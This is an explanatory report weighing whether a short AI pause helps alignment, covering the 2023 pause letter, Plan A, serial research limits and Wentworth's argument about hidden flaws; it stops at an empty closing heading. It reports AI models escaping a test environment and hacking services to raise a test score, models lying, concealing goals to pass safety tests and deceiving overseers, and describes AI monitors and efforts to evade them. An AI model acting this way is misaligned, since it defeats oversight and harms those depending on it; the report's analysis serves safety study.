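# Is an AI pause worth having if it is too short to solve alignment?

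## What an AI pause is and why its length is disputed

An AI pause is a halt, for a stated time, to the development of AI systems more capable than the best that already exist. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a small number of companies build. Most would let people keep using today's systems and let developers of small or specialised models carry on much as before. Supporters want the time for purposes such as creating new laws and regulators, but mainly for alignment, which is the hardest to put a date on.

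Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) similarly defines it as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Developers cannot yet do this reliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models were apparently trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

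That episode did little lasting damage. Advocates of a pause fear that the same kind of failure will occur in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that humans will then be unable to stop or repair it.

A superintelligence might also arrive quickly. Takeoff is the period in which AI automates AI research and capabilities rise from roughly human level to superintelligence. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors (Fortune, 2026), so each generation can help build the next one sooner. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, explains why speed is itself dangerous. People learned to make cars safer from the manageable harms of early cars, but if five years of AI progress happen in one, the equivalent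 small accidents may never occur, or may come too close together for anyone to act on them.

### Why more time might help

An AI pause stops capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research continues. Safety research, of which alignment is a large part, makes systems do what people want. Without a pause, superintelligence arrives whenever capability research produces it, however far alignment research has progressed. In *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate among people who already took the danger seriously, Scott Alexander (2023) described the main benefit of a pause as giving alignment research "time to catch up".

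People have suggested many ways to use a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, who would like much better interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model), outside auditors with real experience overseeing AI companies, and a large effort to automate alignment research.

In practice, alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate. Alignment researchers learn more when they can experiment on advanced models, and a pause delays those models too. Alexander points out that during a pause chips would keep improving and algorithms would improve nearly as fast as before, so developers could quickly make up some of the lost ground once it ended. A two-year pause might therefore delay dangerous AI by rather less than two years. The effective delay is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive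 because of the pause.

A pause is also different from a slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately reduced rate. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to braking a car. "Pacing", the term many in the industry now prefer, is more like declining to bolt a rocket engine to it. Some supporters of pacing envision progress much faster than today's but slower than unrestrained AI self-improvement would produce.

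A slowdown can still cause a long delay. If developers spread one year of full-speed development over three years, they finish two years later, as they would after a two-year halt. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed a slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the dangerous stretch of development would then take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The rest of this report mostly discusses pauses because their length is easier to state, but much of the reasoning also applies to slowdowns that cause the same delay.

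### The letter of 2023 and its critics

The dispute about length goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

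The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed an ambitious programme for a six-month pause. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which would be audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on measures including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

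The Future of Life Institute, which proposed the best-known AI pause, did not expect all this to be finished by September 2023, when the pause would have ended. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published about a week after the letter, its staff conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They still defended the pause, hoping that competing companies would use it to coordinate and that the call for it would channel political will towards the longer task.

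Critics replied within a day, and many of their objections were not about the pause's length. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) collected a range of them. The linguist Emily Bender said the letter hyped AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about the harms existing systems already cause. Others predicted that China would keep developing AI anyway.

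Some critics objected to the six-month length. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the proposal with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* (2023). Ng guessed that human-level AI might be 30 to 50 years away, and could not see how a short pause would help with some 49 and a half years of work still to come. LeCun thought it was too early to work on the safety of such systems, and compared it to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, explained that he had refused to sign because he thought the danger was so serious that the letter asked for "too little".

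Ng and Yudkowsky strongly disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both thought six months was tiny compared with the work that remained. A person can make that comparison without settling any other question about AI.

Alexander reports that the organisers of a debate on pausing later that year could not find anyone to argue for a plain six-month halt, although many participants had signed the letter. He calls it a compromise that nobody really supported. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big model anyway, in which case the pause would have caused almost no delay. Alexander considered extra time for alignment a real benefit, but thought this sort of pause was badly designed to provide it.

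No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the Institute co-founder who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies.

The Institute's next large campaign, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, did not specify a number of months. The statement, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. In principle, this condition avoids the dispute about length, because the ban would last as long as the safety work takes, provided the scientists are right when they reach consensus. The dispute returns if a government will agree to no more than two years.

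### From hypothetical to practical

For about three years, the debate over an AI pause was mostly hypothetical. That changed in 2026, as AI began to speed up AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates this acceleration to roughly that summer. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop the technical and political means to slow the field later if AI started to improve faster than people could understand or control it. They did not ask for a pause or an immediate slowdown.

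Others think a later pause would come too late. The AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic estimates that, without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. Jurkovic concludes that in a substantial share of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment during takeoff, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months.

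Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI has begun to halt parts of its work for short periods and expects to do so again. Actual and proposed delays now range from a couple of weeks to well over a decade, and people who want a long pause have to decide what they think of a short one.

### The question, stated exactly

Suppose that without a pause, superintelligence would arrive in three years, and that alignment researchers working at their usual rate would need thirteen years to reach some stated standard of safety. The required time, T, is the ten-year difference. T is smaller than the total amount of work left because it excludes the three years available without a pause.

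Now suppose that governments agree to a pause of P years, where P is two, and for simplicity that the effective delay is also two years. Superintelligence then arrives in year five, with eight years of alignment work still undone. To judge whether a pause is worth anything when P is less than T, we first have to establish whether it lowers the chance of catastrophe compared with no pause. If it doesn't, there is no benefit to weigh against the drawbacks, such as a longer wait for useful applications of AI.

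On the step view, a pause reduces risk only if it lasts long enough to solve alignment. An unfinished solution fails when applied to a superintelligence, so a shorter pause delays the catastrophe without changing its probability.

On the gradual view, each added month of delay reduces risk somewhat. Researchers find and fix some problems in that month, and one of those might otherwise have led to disaster.

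A graph of the risk of catastrophe against the length of the pause shows how the two views differ. On the step view, the line is flat until T, drops straight down, and is flat again after that. On the gradual view, the line slopes downward from the start, though not necessarily at a constant rate, since the early months might reduce the risk more or less than the later ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30% with no pause and 5% with a pause of ten years (T). On the step view, a two-year pause leaves the risk at 30%. On the gradual view, if the risk falls in a straight line, a two-year pause removes a fifth of the 25-point difference and lowers the risk to 25%. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how much good a ten-year pause would do, but give opposite advice about a two-year one.

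All of this assumes that the pause lasts its full length, which a real one might not. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, guessed in *We're not ready* (2023) that a pause would be bad overall if it had spotty enforcement, no effect on hardware or algorithms, and a good chance of reversal when the other party took power. Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters in Alexander's survey, had the opposite worry, that a temporary pause might continue indefinitely. Both are predictions about politics and enforcement, separate from how much a given length of time is worth. On the graph, a two-year pause that collapses after five months counts as a five-month pause, and any harm from the collapse is extra.

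## What would count as enough alignment, and how long it might take

In the example above, alignment researchers needed ten years beyond the undisturbed schedule to reach "some stated standard of safety". How long they need depends heavily on the standard. People who give estimates do not always say which standard they mean, so they can disagree about the number of years because they have different standards in mind.

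### Four standards of safety

Containment is the least demanding standard. Developers keep an AI in guarded data centres, monitor it with other systems, and get useful work out of it. The AI may be misaligned, provided that it cannot escape or do serious damage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the AI Futures Project's slowdown proposal, Scott Alexander thinks careful developers could contain AIs as capable as the best human experts, but not a superintelligence.

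The next standard is AI systems trustworthy enough to take over further alignment research from humans, a step called handoff. After handoff, people no longer check most of the work, so the AIs must honestly try to do it well, even on open-ended questions where people could not tell a good answer from a bad one. They also need good judgement, because an honest AI could still design a flawed successor and sincerely recommend it. However, these AIs need only be about as capable as top human researchers, so developers can reach this standard without knowing how to align anything smarter.

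A stricter standard is high confidence that a superintelligence would be aligned. *The Problem*, by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, argues that this would be very hard to achieve. Companies currently make AI systems behave by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. But many of the problems that matter in a superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". For example, an AI too weak to overpower anyone has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do with more power. MIRI considers the odds of success extraordinarily low if someone builds superintelligence within the next decade.

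The most demanding standard is a mathematical proof that the system will behave as intended, even in untested situations. Alexander describes a best case in which researchers replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it.

Few people insist on such a proof. In the discussion of *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 post by MIRI's Nate Soares, one participant argues that deductive proof cannot settle whether a system is aligned, although theorems on narrower questions may help. The same discussion quotes Yudkowsky denying that he wants "provable" alignment. He is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism doesn't come from setting the bar too high.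 He thinks the field is not on course to meet even that standard.

### A year or two, or many years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the shorter estimates. He wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

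Amodei's reason is that researchers now have models worth studying. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in relevant ways, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and he thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from them about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when it is built badly.

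Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026, where he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He still prefers slowing down to a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about the risks more than he argues for it.

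The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which said that getting the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". Lifland and his colleagues do not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. They call those plans nebulous. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so they conclude that the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

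Amodei's September estimate and Lifland's reply could both be right. If the risk of catastrophe were 40% and two well-used years cut it to 15%, those years would have greatly reduced the risk, as Amodei says, but it still wouldn't be very small. The two do seem to disagree about whether a slowdown among American companies alone could make the risk very small. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that it could, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so.

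Both estimates are judgements by people who know the field well. Nobody has a complete list of the unsolved problems or knows how long each would take to solve.

### Why a few months are probably too few

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that a few months are probably not enough for alignment work and that it will probably take more than a year (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, interview recorded in July 2026).

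One difficulty is that failures can stay hidden. The Hugging Face attack was visible, so OpenAI could investigate it and try to prevent the next one. An AI that understands its own situation and has goals its developers didn't intend might conceal them until it no longer needs to. If it did, it would pass safety tests just as a safe AI would. Researchers can fix ordinary software quickly because they can see at once whether a fix has worked, but they may not be able to tell whether they have fixed the most dangerous kinds of misalignment.

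Kokotajlo also expects repeated interruptions. AI may go through several changes of basic method on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs and adjustments. At several points, developers may have to halt, reassess, and restart a training run with a different design. Each halt could be short, but six halts of four months each, for example, would add up to two years.

There are also safety taxes, the extra money, computing power or time it takes to build a safer system. Kokotajlo's main example is how models reason. Today's models work through long problems in written text that people can read, called a chain of thought. Developers might find it more efficient to let a model pass its internal numerical states directly from one step to the next, a method called "neuralese". That would hide the reasoning and could break the safety techniques that rely on reading it.

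Kokotajlo supposes that neuralese might be five times as efficient. A company that kept the readable method would then need five times the computing power to get the same result. If its computing power doubled every year, catching up would take about two years and four months.

Cleaning up training data also takes time. Kokotajlo says that some of the coding tasks companies train their models on are probably impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies look for such tasks and remove or repair them, but they have more urgent things to do while they are racing each other. With more time, they could make the data much better.

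Kokotajlo thinks humans working alone probably couldn't solve the whole alignment problem in a decade. He finds it plausible that developers could solve it in a few years if they had a billion aligned AI researchers, each as capable as a human expert and thinking 100 times as fast.

### The stages of Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, is largely a plan for getting those AI researchers safely, written as a scenario. In it, according to the project's announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. AI keeps improving slowly until the mid-2030s, when the two countries halt its progress at about the level of top human experts.

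The plan begins with containment. Several AIs, trained by different companies, monitor each AI at work. Other teams train AIs to get past the monitors, and when one succeeds, they strengthen the system. Astral Codex Ten adds that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out through them would take decades. Kokotajlo thinks developers can make this work for human-level AIs and tasks, because a human expert can still tell whether an AI has done such a task correctly.

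Once containment is in place, researchers can study the contained AIs, which will probably turn out to be misaligned. They can change the training, see how the AIs' behaviour changes, and use interpretability to check what the AIs are thinking. They can also redesign the AIs to rely more on readable reasoning. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this work, with huge investment, could produce AIs that are honest and cooperative for reasons researchers understand.

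He calls this alignment non-robust. Researchers might be able to explain how an AI learned honesty and find no sign of secret plans, but they could not prove that it would stay honest in a situation they had never tested. They also could not be sure that its successors would be honest, because the AI might make a mistake in designing them.

Non-robust alignment would still provide a large workforce of AIs that genuinely try to help, and in the next stage they would do most of the alignment research. Alexander imagines them putting in tens of billions of researcher-years. They might invent AI systems that people can understand by design, or prove important facts about how a system will behave. If they can do neither, developers might rely on a chain of trust, in which each thoroughly trusted generation of AI designs the next.

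Governments give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons only when they are very certain the AIs are fully aligned. Alexander thinks aligning a superintelligence is even harder, and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure of it, people should give them that long.

Alexander explains that the planners behind Plan A want to finish within a decade or two partly because the agreement could collapse, or one side could build dangerous AI on hidden chips. The plan's ten-year delay is not a forecast of how long alignment will take, and the plan would let governments keep extending the pause if the problem were still unsolved in 2040.

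Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, which assumes a decade of unusual international cooperation. That figure is for catastrophe in general, and the plan could also fail politically, but few people would call 15% "very small". Plan A gives only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will try anything like it, and 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's overall view that people will not solve these problems in time.

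Some commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A want a much longer delay. One prefers a version of the plan that focuses on restricting chips, and thinks it could provide 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another would use the time to make humans more intelligent before anyone attempts superintelligence, and suspects we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

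### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

Research is parallel when many people can do different parts of it at the same time. For example, a thousand people can each test a model for a different flaw. Research is serial when each step depends on the one before. If researchers need a new concept to design the right experiment, hiring a thousand people to run the experiment will not help until someone has found the concept.

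Soares illustrates the difference with a simple model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of these into independent five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join.

All four long projects can run at once, so the minimum is 25 years. Researchers have just enough time if superintelligence is 26 years away, but they fail if it is 24 years away, even if they have finished all 900 years of parallel work. Soares made up these numbers for illustration, but he believes serial time is a key resource for alignment.

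He expects studying the behaviour of existing models to be mostly parallel work and building a theory of how minds work to be mostly serial. Some researchers suspect that alignment needs ten to thirty years of serial theoretical work, because it depends on getting abstract ideas exactly right and people may have to discard several sets of ideas first. If so, a two-year programme would be too short even with an enormous safety budget.

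A commenter on Soares's post objects that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can go much faster when more people join, as it does in wartime. Another commenter replies that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Engineers can work in parallel once someone has found a basic method.

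This disagreement matters for Amodei's estimate. If making use of his "gold mine" of current models mostly requires more researchers, a year or two of concentrated effort could achieve a great deal. But if researchers still lack the concepts they need to know what to look for, much of that effort may go into the wrong experiments.

### How AI researchers could shorten the wait

AI labour might speed up even serial work. Adding AI researchers speeds up parallel work, as adding human ones does, but an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person also speeds up thinking that can't be divided among researchers. If Soares's 25-year projects consisted entirely of thinking, such an AI could finish one in six months.

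Some researchers therefore think the work after handoff might take only months. Suppose that at handoff a company runs 60,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and 50 times as fast. Together they do three million years of human work per year. The company assigns a fifth of them, 12,000, to alignment and uses the rest to make AI more capable. In two months, each of the 12,000 does more than eight years of human work, for a total of 100,000 years. In six months they do 300,000 years of work, and they would do even more if the AIs improved during that time.

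In those months, the AIs would have to align a somewhat more capable successor, which would then align the next one, but they would not have to produce a complete theory of alignment. This process works only if, at every stage, people and AIs know how to align the next system before anyone builds it. A commenter on Soares's post calls this condition "alignment escape velocity."

However, faster thinking does not speed up every part of research. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) describes two limits on automated research. The first is that some calculations in an experiment, such as a training run, must wait for earlier ones to finish. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one.

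Suppose one of Soares's 25-year projects includes 5 years of experiments that nobody can speed up. AIs that think 50 times as fast would reduce the other 20 years to about five months, but the project would still take almost five and a half years. AIs that think 500 times as fast would save only a few more months.

The second limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model can share code and notes more easily than people can, but they tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

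Trammell is mainly concerned with how fast AI itself will advance. The same limits could therefore slow takeoff, leaving more time for alignment. During a pause, though, only the limits' effect on alignment research matters.

Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people. They would do 100 billion years of human work each year, over 100,000 times as much as the 12,000 AIs in the two-month calculation. Yet he expects them to need a few years. He wants a robust solution, whereas the two-month estimate requires only that each generation of AI can safely produce the next.

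### The AIs must be trustworthy first

An obvious objection to relying on AI researchers is that the two-month calculation starts with AIs that already try hard to do the right thing, even when nobody can check their work. The argument that aligned AIs could solve alignment therefore seems largely circular. Alexander calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem".

It helps to separate the work before handoff from the work after it. Let *a* be the number of years needed to produce trustworthy AI researchers, *b* the years of further work at human speed, and *s* the factor by which AI labour speeds up that further work. The total is then

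*a* + *b*/*s*

If *a* is 3, *b* is 30 and *s* is 50, the total is 3.6 years. Doubling the work before handoff adds three years, while doubling the work after handoff to 60 years adds about seven months. The extra time required is the total minus the years available without a pause.

AI labour can also shorten the period before handoff, but by less. Contained AIs can write code, run experiments and look for flaws in one another's work, and people can check the results. They help less with questions whose answers people can't check, because an AI that is not yet trustworthy might give a subtly wrong answer. As long as humans have to review the important results, the speed of their review limits progress.

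The objection is therefore right that the calculation does not show alignment to be quick, since it gives no information about *a*. But if the calculation is correct, humans need to directly align only AIs at about their own level, not a superintelligence. They can contain a human-level AI, study it, and retrain it if something goes wrong. This gives them several attempts, which MIRI says they will not get with a superintelligence.

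Kokotajlo thinks that people could probably do this with enough time if they carried out Plan A really well. He told 80,000 Hours that MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail at this step, because they think the people in charge would approve AIs that seemed aligned but were not. An AI capable enough to do research that humans can't check may also be capable enough to mislead them about it. In that case the 100,000 labour-years would be worse than useless, since people would be building a superintelligence on research from AIs that did not share their goals.

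Honesty might not be enough either. In a discussion titled *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors agrees that making AIs philosophically competent enough for handoff "may be very difficult and not happen by default". Alignment research involves questions such as what it would mean for a mind unlike any existing one to be honest, and even an honest AI might answer them badly. The author hopes that giving many people access to roughly human-level AIs for many years would help expose such weaknesses. A shorter pause would leave less time for that.

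Researchers can gather some evidence on whether they would recognise a trustworthy AI. Plan A has them deliberately create misaligned AIs under tight containment to study the AIs' behaviour, and researchers can also use such AIs to test their detection methods. If the methods keep missing these deliberate flaws, handoff is clearly premature. Catching every one would be encouraging, although a flaw that arose by itself might be harder to find.

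## The argument that only a long enough pause helps

On the step view, a two-year pause leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged if alignment needs ten more years. In most fields this would be an odd thing to believe. A car with good seat belts and bad brakes is safer than a car with neither, so half-finished safety work is worth having. The case for treating superintelligence differently has three premises:

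1. One fatal flaw is enough. A fatal flaw is a defect in an AI's alignment that would cause catastrophe if it remained in a superintelligence.
2. There is no second try. Once a flawed superintelligence exists, nobody can switch it off and correct the mistake.
3. The worst flaws do not show in weaker systems, so developers cannot find them beforehand by building AIs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

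If all this is true, solving only part of alignment ends as badly as solving none of it. If a superintelligence built without a pause would have 50 fatal flaws, and two years of extra work removed 49 of them, the last one would still cause the catastrophe, only two years later.

### One fatal flaw is enough

This premise is partly true by definition. Its substantive claim is that a superintelligence built on unfinished alignment work would almost always have at least one fatal flaw.

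The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, explains why a small defect might become fatal. Ordinary industries are full of serious problems that nobody fixes, but these can only get so bad before people notice the damage. A superintelligence would pursue its goals far harder than any industry can. The gap between what people approve of and what they want does limited harm in a weak AI, but a superintelligence trained by rewarding whatever looked good to people would put all its effort into looking good. Wentworth imagines the result as a "Potemkin village world" that looks splendid but may have no living humans behind the facade.

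A commenter on the post replies that early experiments reduce the odds of getting something big wrong, as opposed to something small. The commenter also argues that developers could aim for AIs that optimise less hard, which would leave some room for mistakes.

Catastrophes also vary in severity. Some researchers think an AI that seized power but cared even slightly about people might leave them the Earth, since that would mean giving up only a tiny share of the resources available in space. Most of them would still call this a catastrophe, because humans would have permanently lost control of their future. But it would be better than extinction, and if unfinished alignment work made that outcome more likely, the work would have been worth something.

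### There is no second try

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Humanity usually recovers from its mistakes and tries again, but in his 2023 essay on the letter calling for a six-month pause, he argues that this time it would not, "because we are all gone".

Even when there is only one try and the outcome is all or nothing, more preparation can improve the odds. Engineers cannot repair most space probes after launch, and a single fault can end a mission, but they still test for as long as they can. Each fault they remove makes success more likely, provided they have some chance of removing them all.

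Developers also get earlier tries at alignment on contained AIs of roughly human ability. Those tries help only if the lessons carry over to a system that nobody can contain, so their value depends heavily on whether developers can find the worst flaws in weaker AIs.

### The worst flaws stay hidden in weaker systems

MIRI's warning about the "first critical try" rests on this premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's proposal for a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that developers have not solved even far easier problems. Users can still craft inputs that make models produce what their developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' best efforts.

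An optimist such as Amodei can cite the same facts, because visible flaws in weak systems give researchers something to practise on. But that practice may not teach them to find hidden flaws. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it might learn to lie only when they can't tell.

A commenter on Wentworth's post describes how this could go wrong. Researchers try a method on weak models and it works very well, so they conclude that this part of alignment was easier than people had feared. As AI approaches superintelligence, the method starts to fail. The researchers may not notice, and if they do, they have too little time left to replace it.

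Wentworth's post has the most developed argument that extra time does not help with hidden flaws. It is about slow takeoffs rather than pauses, but a slow takeoff, like a pause, gives developers longer to test and correct their systems. If anything, the argument is stronger for a pause, because the models researchers can test stop improving.

### The air conditioner

Wentworth begins with a portable air conditioner that had an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars on Amazon. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose. Outdoor air, which is usually hot when people use air conditioners, then leaks into the house to replace it. The machine cools the space in front of it but draws heat into the rest of the house. A second hose would avoid this. Only four of the 104 reviews gave one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the problem.

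He concludes that people fix major problems only when the problems are obvious, and that waiting does not make them obvious. Customers who have not noticed the hot air will not notice it after a few more years. His other examples are charities that achieve little and medical findings that fail to replicate.

He then applies this to AI. Developers will probably fix visible problems anyway, and alignment is hard because of the hidden ones. More trial and error therefore helps mainly with the parts that were already easy.

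Many commenters criticized the example. One estimated that a single hose reduces efficiency by 25% to 30%, but that customers overestimate the machine's value by only about 10%, since they care most about the room they are sitting in. The commenter added that US energy regulators included the leak in their efficiency ratings. Wentworth replied that the official test gives 80% of its weight to conditions where it is only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors, and that the leak hardly matters in those conditions.

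He later tested a machine, after publishing his predictions. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that his main prediction was wrong, as were his critic's. By the measure he had chosen in advance, the second hose helped much less than either had expected, though he thinks the measure mostly failed to capture what he intended.

The air conditioner example is weaker than it first looked, because experts had known about the flaw for years and some customers may have accepted it in exchange for a cheaper, simpler machine. But hidden problems do exist in other fields, and we can't learn how many there are in AI by studying air conditioners.

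Another commenter questioned whether developers will fix the visible problems. An AI copying itself across the internet and causing blackouts would be an obvious problem, but so are pandemics, which people have failed to prevent for millennia. Wentworth agreed that this was fair. If developers in a hurry would leave even known flaws in place, a short pause could at least give them time to fix them.

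### Can more time find the last fatal flaw?

The most useful exchange began with a commenter who thought Wentworth's central claim was wrong. The commenter argued that a whole community will be looking for the hard problems and is more likely to find them with more time. Some problems are also better hidden than others. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to do better. They might miss a problem after weeks of this but find it after months or years.

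Wentworth answered with a toy model in which a group of people with fixed skills looks for problems in a system. Given enough time, the group can find 80% of the problems, but it will never find the rest because nobody in it will think to ask the right questions. It finds half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on.

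Both of the commenter's observations are true in this model. Yet after a little over two years, the group has found more than 79% of all the problems, and nearly all the rest are unfindable. If any of those is fatal, more searching will not prevent the catastrophe. Wentworth therefore thought the commenter had to show that none of the unfindable problems is fatal.

The commenter needed only "something weaker", namely some probability that no such problem exists. The toy model assumes that disaster is certain, so extra time is worthless in it. But people don't know how difficult alignment is, so they should give some weight to the possibility that their actions can prevent disaster. If they can, extra time will usually help.

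Wentworth did not dispute the logic, but he thought there was only a tiny chance that trial and error could find every fatal problem. He said that would be "one hell of a miracle" and called the possibility "strategically irrelevant".

He also denied that disaster is certain, because trial and error is not the only way to find problems. He thinks researchers could develop mathematical tools that show what is happening inside an AI, and that good enough tools would find every problem. A pause would give them more time to develop these tools. In his view, more time to experiment on weak AIs would add little, since theorists can learn almost as much from other goal-directed systems that already exist.

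The commenter suggested three other ways time with more powerful AIs might help. Researchers could demonstrate alignment problems to persuade more colleagues to work on safety, they could try out proposed solutions, and they could use the AIs to do alignment research. Wentworth replied that demonstrations and trials work only for problems people can see. He expected AIs to become good at the hard parts of alignment at about the same time as AI research in general, and he thought takeoff would already have happened by then.

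The commenter disputed this last point, arguing that AI might automate half of both alignment and capabilities research before takeoff. AI might be more useful for alignment than for capabilities, or takeoff might need more computing power than some alignment work does. A leading developer could also choose to use its AIs for alignment instead of for building better AIs.

A pause would impose that choice on every developer, which considerably weakens Wentworth's reply. AIs that are good at both kinds of research would not necessarily cause a takeoff if developers were allowed to use them only for alignment. By 2026, AI had also begun to speed up AI research without immediately leading to superintelligence. Wentworth could still answer that these AIs are not yet good at the hard parts of alignment, and a pause would stop developers from building ones that are.

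### Six months or fifty years

In another thread under the post, a commenter asked Wentworth whether the chance of a major alignment failure is roughly the same for takeoffs of six months, two years and ten years, or whether it falls as takeoff gets longer but never below some minimum.

Wentworth said that trial and error would reveal roughly as many problems in six months as in 50 years. The extra time might reveal a few more, but many would remain that trial and error would never reveal. He expected people to notice most problems within minutes or not at all, because they either have the mental tools to ask the right question or they don't, and most people stop acquiring such tools at a meaningful rate after they leave school.

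The commenter doubted this. Over 50 years, visitors would wander into other parts of the house and find them strangely hot, and eventually someone would suspect the air conditioner. The Romans did not know how malaria spreads, but they worked out that it had something to do with bad air. Alignment researchers are also far from typical customers. If a problem has gone unnoticed for six months, that suggests only that such problems tend to take something like a year or more to notice, not that they take forever.

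Wentworth compares the situation to a coin that has landed heads 50 times in a row. A sensible person would suspect that the coin has two heads, rather than a very small chance of landing tails. Similarly, he takes seriously the possibility that the chance of noticing a given problem is exactly zero.

The commenter accepted that some fatal problems might never be noticed, but pointed out that this only sets a minimum chance of failure, well above zero, however long takeoff lasts. To show that time hardly matters, Wentworth also has to show that the chance of failure gets close to that minimum very early. He suggested that this takes about a week. The commenter saw no good argument for that figure, and the thread ended there.

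The commenter seems to be right. The risk could fall from 95% to 65% over ten years without going below a floor of 60%, and most people would consider that drop a large benefit.

### A worked example

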